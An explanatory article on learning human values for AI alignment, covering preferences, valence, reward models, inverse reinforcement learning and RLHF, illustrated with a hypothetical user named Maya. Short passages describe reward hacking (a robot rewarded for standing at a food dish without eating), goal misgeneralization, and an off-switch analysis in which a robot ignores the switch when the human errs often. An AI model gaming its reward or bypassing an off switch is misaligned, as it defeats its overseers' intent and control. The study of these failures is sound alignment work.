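# Learning human values from feelings and preferences in order to align AI

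## What values, preferences, feelings and reward are

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to build AI systems that learn from evidence what people value and then act on those values. The evidence might be what people choose, what they say or how they feel. Some proposals instead use the brain's reward system. Researchers take this approach because a system that plans and acts needs a standard for ranking outcomes, and nobody has managed to write down the human standard in full.

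Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a very capable system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. The system could still steal resources, wreck the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnap people for experiments. A designer could forbid these actions, but not the ones nobody had thought of. Soares draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when a goal mentions only some of the things that matter, a system that pushes hard on it will often drive the rest to extremes. A clever system would understand what its designers meant, but this doesn't help much because it may not act on it. People likewise use contraceptives even though they know roughly why evolution made sex pleasurable.

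Soares points out that programmers cannot write out a rule for recognising cats in a video either, so they train a system on examples of cats. Perhaps they could do the same with values. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) compares this to how children pick up values as they grow, and credits the suggestion partly to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was worried about very intelligent machines built by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to maximise its total reward. Such a machine's goal is reward, which differs from human goals, so Dewey expected the two to conflict.

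Dewey's alternative uses utility functions. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible course of events a number for how good it is. A value learner starts with a whole pool of them, each with a probability of being the right one, and the probabilities shift as evidence comes in. In the summary in LessWrong's *Value learning*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety, the probability of each utility function U depends on the history of interactions h. The value learner then rates a history by the weighted average

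Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

taken over all the candidates. Suppose an assistant has two candidates left. One, with probability 0.7, gives an early night 10 points and a late one 2. The other, with probability 0.3, gives the early night 4 and the late one 8. If neither evening would teach the assistant anything new, the early night scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and the late one 3.8.

In principle this works for any utility function, provided the designer decides beforehand what counts as evidence about it. Most of the later disagreement is about that condition.

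How to define these terms is still an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists defining a system's purpose as a separate research area from building the system and checking that it works. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature up to November 2023 and analysed 172 papers on value alignment, the wider project of making AI act in line with human values. The definitions varied and were often shallow, and some papers gave none. This is probably partly because the key terms come from several disciplines that use them differently.

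### Preferences and feelings

A preference is a ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as someone's evaluation of one thing compared with another. "Ana would rather have tea than coffee" states a preference, but "Tea is good" does not, because it doesn't say who is judging or compare tea with anything else.

In the nineteenth century, most economists held that people choose for the sake of pleasure, and that preferring tea just means getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank things. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far. Economists still distinguish between a revealed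 preference, which is the ranking implied by a person's choices, and a stated preference, which is the ranking the person reports. When the two differ, a value learner has to decide how far to trust each. Methods that train AI on human feedback also face this problem, since they draw on philosophy, economics, control theory and machine learning, and each field, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has its own assumptions about what a preference is.

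Formal theories usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Real preferences have gaps, sometimes because the person hasn't thought about the options and sometimes because the options are hard to compare. The encyclopedia's example is comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) treats such uncertainty about one's own values as normal and proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine them before choosing has positive expected utility. An AI should therefore be wary of inferring a person's ranking too early, because the person may not have formed one yet.

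Affect is the felt side of an emotion or an evaluation. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes it as a general sense of feeling that continues throughout the day and is much simpler than emotion. In *Valence*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she uses "valence" to mean how pleasant or unpleasant that feeling is. The philosopher Luca Barlassina uses the word the same way in a separate work, also titled *Valence*, so pain has negative valence and elation has positive.

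Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, uses "valence" differently. In Byrnes's introduction to the *Valence series*, valence is a signal in the brain that attaches to a thought. When it is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. When it is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. For example, someone who is cold goes upstairs for a sweater. The climb is mildly unpleasant, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence in this sense, because it moves the person to act. Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the valence is positive. This makes the word more useful for explaining behaviour than for judging it, since even an action that someone bitterly regrets had positive valence at the time.

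Byrnes's valence is closer to what psychologists call wanting, the pull towards a thing, and Barrett's is closer to what they call liking, the pleasure of having it. Wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain, so a person can have one without much of the other.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the agent (the system learning and acting) into a number. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. The two differ even in very simple cases.

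Imagine a robot in a box. A door slides open, then a bell rings, then food arrives and the trial ends. The reward function pays 1 for food and 0 for everything else. The robot keeps a value for the door and one for the bell, both 0 at the start, and corrects each of them as the trial moves on:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next event − old value)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ makes a distant reward count for less than a near one. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bell's value is 0.5 after the first meal, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it approaches 1. The door's value rises later because it comes only from the bell's value. It is 0 after the first meal, 0.225 after the second and 0.45 after the third, and it approaches 0.9. The reward function has never rewarded the bell itself, but a robot that chooses where to go by value will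 still head for it. The robot will keep doing so for a while if the food stops coming, since each trial without food only halves the bell's value.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish two kinds of reward in animals. Primary rewards were hard-wired by evolution because they mattered for reproduction, while secondary rewards are learned predictors of primary ones that come to act as rewards themselves. This learning is partly visible in the brain. According to *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, cells that release the chemical dopamine respond at first to an unexpected sip of juice or piece of apple. When a tone or a light regularly comes before the food, their response to the food shrinks and their response to the signal grows. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*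 reports that in monkeys, the size of the coming reward changed the dopamine response at 17 of 37 recording sites, and at 16 of those 17 a large reward brought more dopamine than a small one. It is less certain that the cells signal simply an amount of value. That was the original interpretation, but *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a long debate over what information the signal carries.

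Human planning adds reasoning to this. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An AI that infers her reward function from her behaviour may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, when she only wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

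where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of some further outcome x. Some invented figures show how it works. Say that flu is worth −100 to Miriam, that staying well is worth 0, and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 15 to 5, so the impact is +10. If the needle hurts a little, r(o) might be −1, and the vaccination has a value of 9 although its reward is negative. An AI that has recorded only "Miriam likes vaccinations" will go wrong as soon as a better way to avoid flu comes along. It will also miss everything else that follows from her wish to stay well.

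A "value function" estimates future reward, while a person's "values" are whatever the person cares about. It is a substantive claim that the brain stores those values as a value function. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes the straightforward version of this claim, in which people decide using explicit representations of value, and those representations are their values. Work on reinforcement learning suggests a finer version with two kinds of representation, one for the reward in an outcome and one for what an action can be expected to lead to. That leaves open which of the two an AI should look for.

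### Where a reward function comes from

Someone or something has to supply the reward function. If a designer writes it, for example by setting a reward of 1 for food, it is called a hand-specified reward.

A model can also learn a reward from people's choices, ratings or reactions, and researchers call the result a reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, uses a reward model that developers fit to people's comparisons of answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the learning into two tasks. The system first learns what each value means, for instance how much a given evening serves health or fun. It then infers from a person's choices how much weight that person gives each value, which can differ even between people who agree on which evenings are healthy.

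An evolved reward comes from selection over many agents or generations, with no designer choosing its content. Singh and colleagues imitated this with a simulated creature in a small grid that had food in one corner and water in another. The creature's fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. As a stand-in for evolution, they searched exhaustively through 3,240 reward functions, letting the creature learn from each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many of these led to higher fitness than any that depended on hunger alone. The best one penalized the creature by 0.05 for each step on which it was hungry and thirsty, and by only 0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it rewarded drinking even though fitness did not count it. A much heavier penalty for thirst did worse, because it made relief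 from thirst so rewarding that it interfered with eating. If human rewards arose in a comparable way, there is no reason to expect them to match the criterion evolution selected for.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Training can fail because the reward is wrong or because the robot learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the robot's designer can't detect eating and so rewards the robot for standing at the food dish. The robot gets the reward by standing there without eating, a failure called specification gaming or reward hacking. Now suppose the designer rewards only eating, but the bell always hung directly above the dish during training. When someone moves the bell across the room, the robot follows it instead of going to the dish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

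In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes gives the usual names for avoiding each failure. Outer alignment means that the reward function matches what the designer wants. Inner alignment means that the learned value function matches the reward a plan would actually bring. Fixing one problem does little to fix the other. A better reward function would have fixed the robot at the dish, but the robot that follows the bell already had a good reward function and needed more varied training.

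### The case of Maya

All of these distinctions matter when an AI assistant has to learn about a person. For example, a hypothetical user named Maya scrolls through videos on her phone until 1 a.m. every night. She feels a strong pull to keep going but gets little pleasure from it, and she regrets it the next morning. She says she values sleep and cannot explain why she picks up the phone. What should the assistant conclude she values?

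Her revealed preference is for the videos, but her stated preference is for sleep. Her affect is no clear guide either, because she wants the videos strongly, likes them only weakly and regrets watching them hours later. When asked why she reaches for the phone, she can't find the reason by introspection, which is observing and reporting one's own mental states. The cause seems to be an unconscious process, one that shapes what she does without her being able to report it.

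The facts given fit two explanations. The phone may have become her bell, a cue that once led to something good and still attracts her. In that case, the assistant could help her put it away without her losing anything. But the late hour may be the only time she has to herself, or the videos may keep her mind off some worry. Then the scrolling is more like Miriam's vaccination, unrewarding in itself and done for the sake of something else, and an assistant that locked the phone at eleven would take that away.

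Researchers who learn values from choices and judgements would fit a reward model to what Maya picks and to what she approves of when asked to compare two evenings. Those who start from feelings would look for the situations that her mind has attached feelings to, and treat those situations as her values. A designer who writes the reward by hand would pick something a machine can measure, such as hours of sleep or smiles, and have the assistant increase it. Others would evolve a reward for the assistant, or copy the human one, so that the assistant cares how Maya gets on. The copy would include the social drives, which are the inborn rewards thought to lie behind compassion, pride, shame and the wish for approval. Some would explain to the assistant in ordinary words how to treat a person well, and let it apply that to Maya without a theory of what her feelings are.

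## Learning values from choices and judgements

An AI assistant can record what Maya does and ask her which of two evenings she prefers, but it can't observe her feelings directly. Many researchers therefore use choices and comparisons as their evidence about values. The case for this is largely practical. Anyone can record a choice, and people who look at the record will usually agree on what was chosen. Comparisons are easy to collect, and they can reveal preferences that people can't put into words, since someone can recognise a tactful letter without being able to write one. Researchers can test a reward learned from choices by checking whether it predicts further choices. They also don't need to know how the brain produces a preference.

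### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell has made the best-known safety argument for learning from behaviour. He argues that it is unsafe to give a very capable machine a fixed objective, because such an objective almost always leaves out something that matters. He proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which cover everything a person might care about. The machine starts out uncertain about what these preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including any choice between options.

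The uncertainty is supposed to keep the machine under control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how good a certain action would be for them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows which case holds, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone.

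Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain disappears if the robot is certain, and it also depends on the person choosing well. If the person in the example makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot should ignore the switch. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

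*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the machine in this kind of game doesn't really learn the person's preferences. It instead models the problem as a signalling game, in which the person sends the machine messages about their preferences, and shows that the person has no incentive to lie. Both versions need a machine that can remain unsure, but neither explains how it would use a record of someone's choices to estimate what they want.

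### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Andrew Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

The observer first records what someone does in each situation. Suppose a man walks to work either along a main road or through a park, and chooses the park on four mornings out of five. To infer his values from these choices, the observer also needs a model of how people's values affect what they choose. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Under that assumption, the man can't prefer either route, because he sometimes takes the other. The only reward that fits his choices makes him indifferent between the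 routes, unless something was different on the morning he took the road.

Later work usually allows for mistakes. In the noisy-choice model, the probability that a person picks action a rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

The sum runs over all the available actions b, and V is the value of an action, including the future reward it leads to. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. Suppose the better of two options is worth 1 more than the other. With β = 0 the person chooses at random and picks the better one 50% of the time. With β = 1 this rises to 73%, with β = 3 to 95%, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the better one. Big mistakes are rarer than small ones, because a larger difference in value makes the worse option less likely. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same rule for the person at the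 off switch but divide by β, so in their paper 0 means perfectly rational.)

The last step is to search for the reward that best explains the record. Suppose the observer considers two candidates equally likely: the park is worth 1 more to the man than the road, or 1 less. With β = 1, each morning in the park is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times as probable under the first candidate as under the second. Each morning on the road favours the second by the same factor. After four mornings in the park and one on the road, the first candidate is about 2.7³, or 20, times as likely as the second, so the observer should be about 95% confident that the man prefers the park. Real systems do this with thousands of possible rewards, or adjust the weights of a neural network until the predicted behaviour matches the record.

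Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The man may like trees, or be avoiding someone who lives on the main road. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this as a key issue and suggests choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour stands out most from the alternatives. That gives the search a single answer, but people's real reasons needn't be the ones that make their behaviour stand out. The noisy-choice formula adds another ambiguity. It contains only the product of β and V, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks exactly like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Later proofs generalise this point, and more data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

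Behaviour also shows only which of the available options a person likes most. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who always picks *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. An observer learns that *a* is best, but not whether *b* is better than *c*, which matters when *a* is unavailable. The obvious remedy is to ask the person which of the two they prefer.

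### Fitting a reward to comparisons

RLHF, the method for training chatbots on human feedback, is built on such questions. People see two answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a number. They adjust it until its numbers predict the people's verdicts as well as possible, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

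P(A is chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β = 1. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a reward of 1.2 and the second a reward of 0.2. It then predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time, since exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.2)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22) = 0.73. If people actually choose it 90% of the time, training will widen the gap between the rewards from 1 to about 2.2. The prediction depends only on this gap, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%. The reward model therefore learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good.

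Finally, developers train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from how it wrote before. They may then collect comparisons of the new answers and repeat the process.

The method worked on robots and video games before anyone applied it to chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems without access to the score of the task they were learning. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them.

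| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but the system never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | The two-legged robot moved forward on one leg |
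| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The last three behaviours are the strongest evidence for the method, because nobody had a good way to write a reward for them. But the researchers gave the feedback for those behaviours themselves, and the robot results with human feedback come from a single run per task. For the Atari games, they estimated that five hours of labour cost about $36 and computing about $25. People had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did, because the reward model scored the rest.

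Human judgement sometimes worked better than the official reward. On one robot task, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and it learned better than from error-free comparisons based on the true reward. They also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. But people had to keep comparing clips as the system changed. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model learned only part of what mattered, and a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

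People in that experiment could also say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, and the researchers left out the incomparable pairs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* says that in the usual procedure for language models, the annotator must always choose one of the answers. Someone who has no view, or who is torn between two things that both matter, then looks the same in the data as someone with a slight preference.

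### Comparisons in frontier training

In 2025 and 2026, developers of the most capable models used comparisons alongside other signals. They can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically, without human judgement. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model learned reasoning from automatic checks and learned to be helpful and harmless partly from reward models fitted to preferences. Comparisons therefore matter most where no test can settle which answer is better, as is the case for most questions about values.

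AI models now make many of the comparisons themselves. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and developers train a reward model on those choices. Moonshot reported in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model had judged pairs of its own answers against written criteria during training. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's written account of Claude's values to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

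This makes comparisons even cheaper to collect, but it changes what they are evidence of. The assistant can learn something about Maya from the evening she picks, but if a model picks for her, the choice reflects what that model learned from other people's writing and ratings, along with its developers' written instructions. Human ratings also have faults, such as tending to reward flattery, and a model trained on them may reproduce those faults in its own choices.

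### Learning several values at once

A single reward number doesn't show why people preferred one answer to another, and it averages over their disagreements. The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) learns each value separately from comparisons, then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives each one.

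The paper illustrates this with two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, the slower route, despite caring more about time. An observer who looked only at which route was faster would wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

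The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one test, firefighters in a burning high-rise weighed professionalism, meaning safe and correct procedure, against saving as many people as possible at any risk to themselves. The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. In the other test, on part of Shanghai's road network, the method reproduced the drivers' routes but sometimes inferred the wrong weights. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the inferred weights were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. The inferred weights wrongly predicted about 5% of this driver's preferences between randomly chosen trips.

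These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents acted only on the listed values, they all agreed on what each value meant, and the method had access to their complete decision rules instead of a sample of their trips. The comparisons also included how much better one trip was than another, which most people could not say.

The same group had already tried a related method on real people in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025). They used data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights on time, cost and comfort matched 80.7% of the choices. Sorting the travellers into three groups with different weights raised this to 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. Business trips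 were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, although the method had no information about the purpose of the trip, which is a good sign that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

The label "comfort" is less reliable. The researchers defined it as fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, they let the model determine which route was more comfortable. The single set of weights placed almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that the model had adjusted the definition of comfort to fit whatever people chose. If so, the method predicted the choices partly by changing what comfort meant.

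*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping to sequences of actions and trains a separate policy for each group, again with simulated people. For an assistant with many users, this would be a compromise between treating everyone alike and learning each person's values from scratch.

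### What these methods would infer about Maya

Suppose the assistant watches Maya for thirty nights and sees her scroll until 1 a.m. on every one. It compares two possibilities, that the videos are worth 1 more to her than sleep or that sleep is worth 1 more, using the noisy-choice model with β = 1. By the same arithmetic as for the man in the park, the thirty nights favour the videos by odds of about ten trillion to one. Lowering β, which treats her choices as more random, shrinks these odds but never makes them favour sleep, because the model never gives the worse option more than a 50% chance. The model can therefore account for an occasional bad night, but not for a habit that goes against what she wants.

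Her comparisons would give a different answer, and that answer would depend on when the assistant asks. If Maya picks the early night in nine out of ten comparisons made at breakfast, the reward model will put it about 2.2 points ahead. If she reverses this in an equal number of comparisons made at midnight, the two sets will cancel out and the model will score the options equally, even though she has a clear preference at both times. The Bradley–Terry formula can't determine which set of comparisons to trust, so someone has to decide.

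A method that learns several values could represent Maya's conflict as a weight on health and a weight on fun. If her real reason is that the late hour is the only time she has to herself, the method could find it only if "time alone" were already on its list of values. Even then, the videos and the time alone always come together, like the fast roads and the fuel savings in Shanghai. Comparisons have an advantage over watching here, because the assistant could ask her to choose between an hour of videos in a full living room and an hour alone without her phone, a choice her evenings never offer. Her answer would help show whether she values the videos or the time alone, if she can judge an evening she hasn't had.

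As long as Russell's machine was unsure what Maya valued, it would have good reason to ask her such questions before it locked her phone. But after thirty nights, a machine that relied on the noisy-choice model would no longer be unsure. It would have little reason to ask her anything, and might start recommending videos. To keep the uncertainty that makes it safe, it would need to allow for people who regularly choose against their own values. That requires some account of how such choices come about, which is the theory of the mind that this approach was meant to avoid.

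## Learning values from feelings

To make sense of Maya's thirty late nights, the assistant needs to understand how people come to choose things they don't value. Some researchers explain this by saying that people develop feelings about things through past experience, and that their choices follow from those feelings. They think an AI should therefore learn the feelings and treat the choices as their effects.

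*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) criticizes the economic concept of preferences for leaving out people's reasons, which Sotala thinks an AI has to know. Economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a decision. This works well for predicting what people will buy, because the prediction doesn't require knowing their reasons.

Choices can misrepresent what a person wants, as in a test of self-control for young children. A child points to one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and gets the treats from the tray they did *not* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. A record of their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, but a single ranking of preferences can't represent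 the second wish. A ranking also doesn't show how someone's values are likely to change, because it leaves out how those values formed.

Sotala's other example is about new situations. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise every transcontinental flight could have led to countless lawsuits for trespass. An AI that had recorded only "landowners should control the air above their land" could not have reached that decision. It would have needed to know how landowners benefited from this control, and that a plane passing far overhead reduced that benefit very little.

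### Concepts that carry a feeling

Sotala defines human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value these concepts, and the situations that go with them, for their own sake. On this view, the brain stores its value function at least partly as affect, so that the thought of home feels good and the thought of an exam feels bad.

Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they seek it out and enjoy it. They start wanting it even before they have tasted it in that state, as one would expect if the brain recalculates value from the body's needs. Feelings also spread to whatever might lead to their source. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion that might lead to an invitation to the zoo. In one survey that Sotala cites, high-school students' feelings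 about images of health-related behaviours predicted how far they engaged in those behaviours. This is only a correlation, so the feelings may have come from the behaviours.

Suppose a child hears a song whenever their grandmother arrives with cake. If the cake has a value of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the song's value rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three visits, just as the bell's value did for the robot. Once the cake stops, the value halves each time the child hears the song, to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. Under this rule, the song would soon have almost no value, yet many adults love songs from their childhood. Sotala allows for both cases by distinguishing instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the link to the original reward breaks, from intrinsic values, which keep it.

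A value could survive in at least two ways. A person may stop meeting the evidence that would correct it, like the person who fears snakes and never goes to the zoo. The second way comes from *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the second part of Byrnes's series on valence, the signal that keeps a thought in mind or drops it. Byrnes thinks that the brain guesses each thought's valence from experience and corrects the guess when an inborn drive, such as hunger or pain, steps in. When no drive steps in, the guess becomes the actual valence and so confirms itself. For the song, the brain then learns from an outcome of 0.875 instead of 0, so the correction is 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.875) = 0 and the song keeps its value. An assistant that traced the song back to the cake and found no cake would wrongly conclude that the song no longer mattered.

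### From a map of feelings to decisions

The AI Sotala proposes would first map what a particular person finds rewarding, which might include food, pleasant emotions, moral intuitions and a need for autonomy. Sotala expects the AI to discover many of these rewards itself. It would then learn which concepts carry positive or negative affect for the person, and use these associations to rank outcomes roughly as the person's brain would. For an outcome the person has never experienced, the AI would predict how rewarding they would find living in it, and so how much they would come to value it.

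On its own, that last step would favour rewiring people's brains so that they enjoyed everything. As a safeguard, Sotala has the AI judge its own plans by the same map. If the person would not approve of the rewiring under their present values, the AI must not do it.

People's feelings also conflict. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. Sotala suggests that the AI could predict how the person would resolve such a conflict by going back and forth between the two perspectives. It could also draw their attention to cases they had overlooked, or nudge them towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided their present values allow nudging. That condition should stop the AI from rewiring people's brains, which would horrify most of them, but it is much weaker against a long series of small nudges that each feel fine.

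Sotala is frank about what the theory lacks:

- It leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning. Less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, and the theory would not have predicted this.
- It is too vague to make new predictions.
- It makes little use of neuroscience, although the brain may have several reinforcement learning systems instead of one.
- It does not yet draw on sociology.
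- It counts liking for more than wanting, which Sotala calls a preliminary conjecture.
- It does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

The last gap is the most awkward, because the addict was one of Sotala's reasons for rejecting preferences. The theory can represent the addict's wish to quit as bad feelings about the idea of being a drug user. To explain why the addict still takes the drug, Sotala would add to the theory separate parts of the mind that pursue short-term and long-term reward.

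### What a feeling tells an observer

Suppose someone tries escamoles, enjoys them, and then learns that they are ant larvae. The person feels disgust. What should an AI conclude?

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell point out that people often talk as if they can be wrong about their own values, as in "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it". They take this literally, arguing that people have beliefs about their values and that felt reward is the evidence for those beliefs.

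A feeling can have causes other than a person's values. The diner may know that they recoil automatically from putting insects in their mouth, whatever they value. To use invented numbers, suppose escamoles are at first equally likely to fit the diner's values or conflict with them. If disgust has a 90% chance of occurring when they conflict and a 10% chance when they fit, then feeling disgust raises the probability of a conflict from 50% to 90%. But if the insect reflex makes disgust 90% likely in both cases, the probability stays at 50%, because the reflex explains the disgust away. Facts can also be evidence. If the diner values health and hears that escamoles are healthy, they should consider it more likely that escamoles fit their values, even without any new feeling.

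This gives an AI a good reason not to treat every feeling as a sign of what a person values, but the AI also needs a way to tell a reflex from a value. It can't simply discount inborn reactions, because that would discount compassion along with the disgust at insects. Byrnes traces all valence back to inborn drives, including the appeal of justice for the oppressed, which probably comes from social drives such as compassion.

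In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Gordon Worley, another AI safety researcher, suggests that many control systems in the brain each produce a valence signal, and that the brain combines these into a single number. Worley thinks values are the experience of that calculation, not something separate that feelings are evidence of. The disgust, the taste and the thought of health all go into the total, which is what escamoles are worth to the diner at that moment. On this view, an AI is aligned with a person if its utility function ranks the possible states of the world as the person's totals do. As evidence that valence is a single thing, Worley quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who notes that Tylenol dulls physical pain, grief and pleasure alike.

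In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley adds that preferences are mostly patterns that observers find in decisions after people have made them. On this view, values are what goes into the decisions, so finding them is a problem for neuroscience. One commenter replied that the process behind a thing may be harder to model than the thing itself, as evolution is harder to model than people. Another accepted that the brain may rate its options on a single scale, but denied that these ratings are what anyone means by "values". The second reply seems stronger, because a disgusted diner's overall rating includes a reaction that the diner may reject a minute later, and Worley admits that the model describes values only at a single moment.

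Carruthers thinks feelings can be mistaken. *On Valence* (2023) argues that valence represents how adaptive something is, rather than being a command ("more of this!"). On that theory, disgust at larvae could be wrong in the way a perception can. But it would be wrong about whether larvae help an animal survive and reproduce, and survival and reproduction are not what people want an AI to pursue on their behalf.

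Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, hoped for an exact mathematical theory of what makes an experience pleasant. If pleasure is a large part of what people value, designers could use such a theory to work out much of what an AI should increase. Johnson also suggested a more modest use. Before an AI carried out a plan, its operators could check how the plan would affect the amount of pleasure in the world, and treat a large drop as a warning. This check would be useful even if people value many other things, but it would miss a plan that took those things away while keeping everyone content.

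Byrnes expects less of feelings than any of the others. *Valence & Normativity* describes the valence of a broad concept as only a learned rule of thumb. For example, Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific economic policies, but the word "capitalism" has positive valence for Byrnes and strongly negative valence for the friend. Sotala's map of concepts could show a deep conflict between them even though they disagree little about what to do. An AI would do better to look at their reactions to particular policies.

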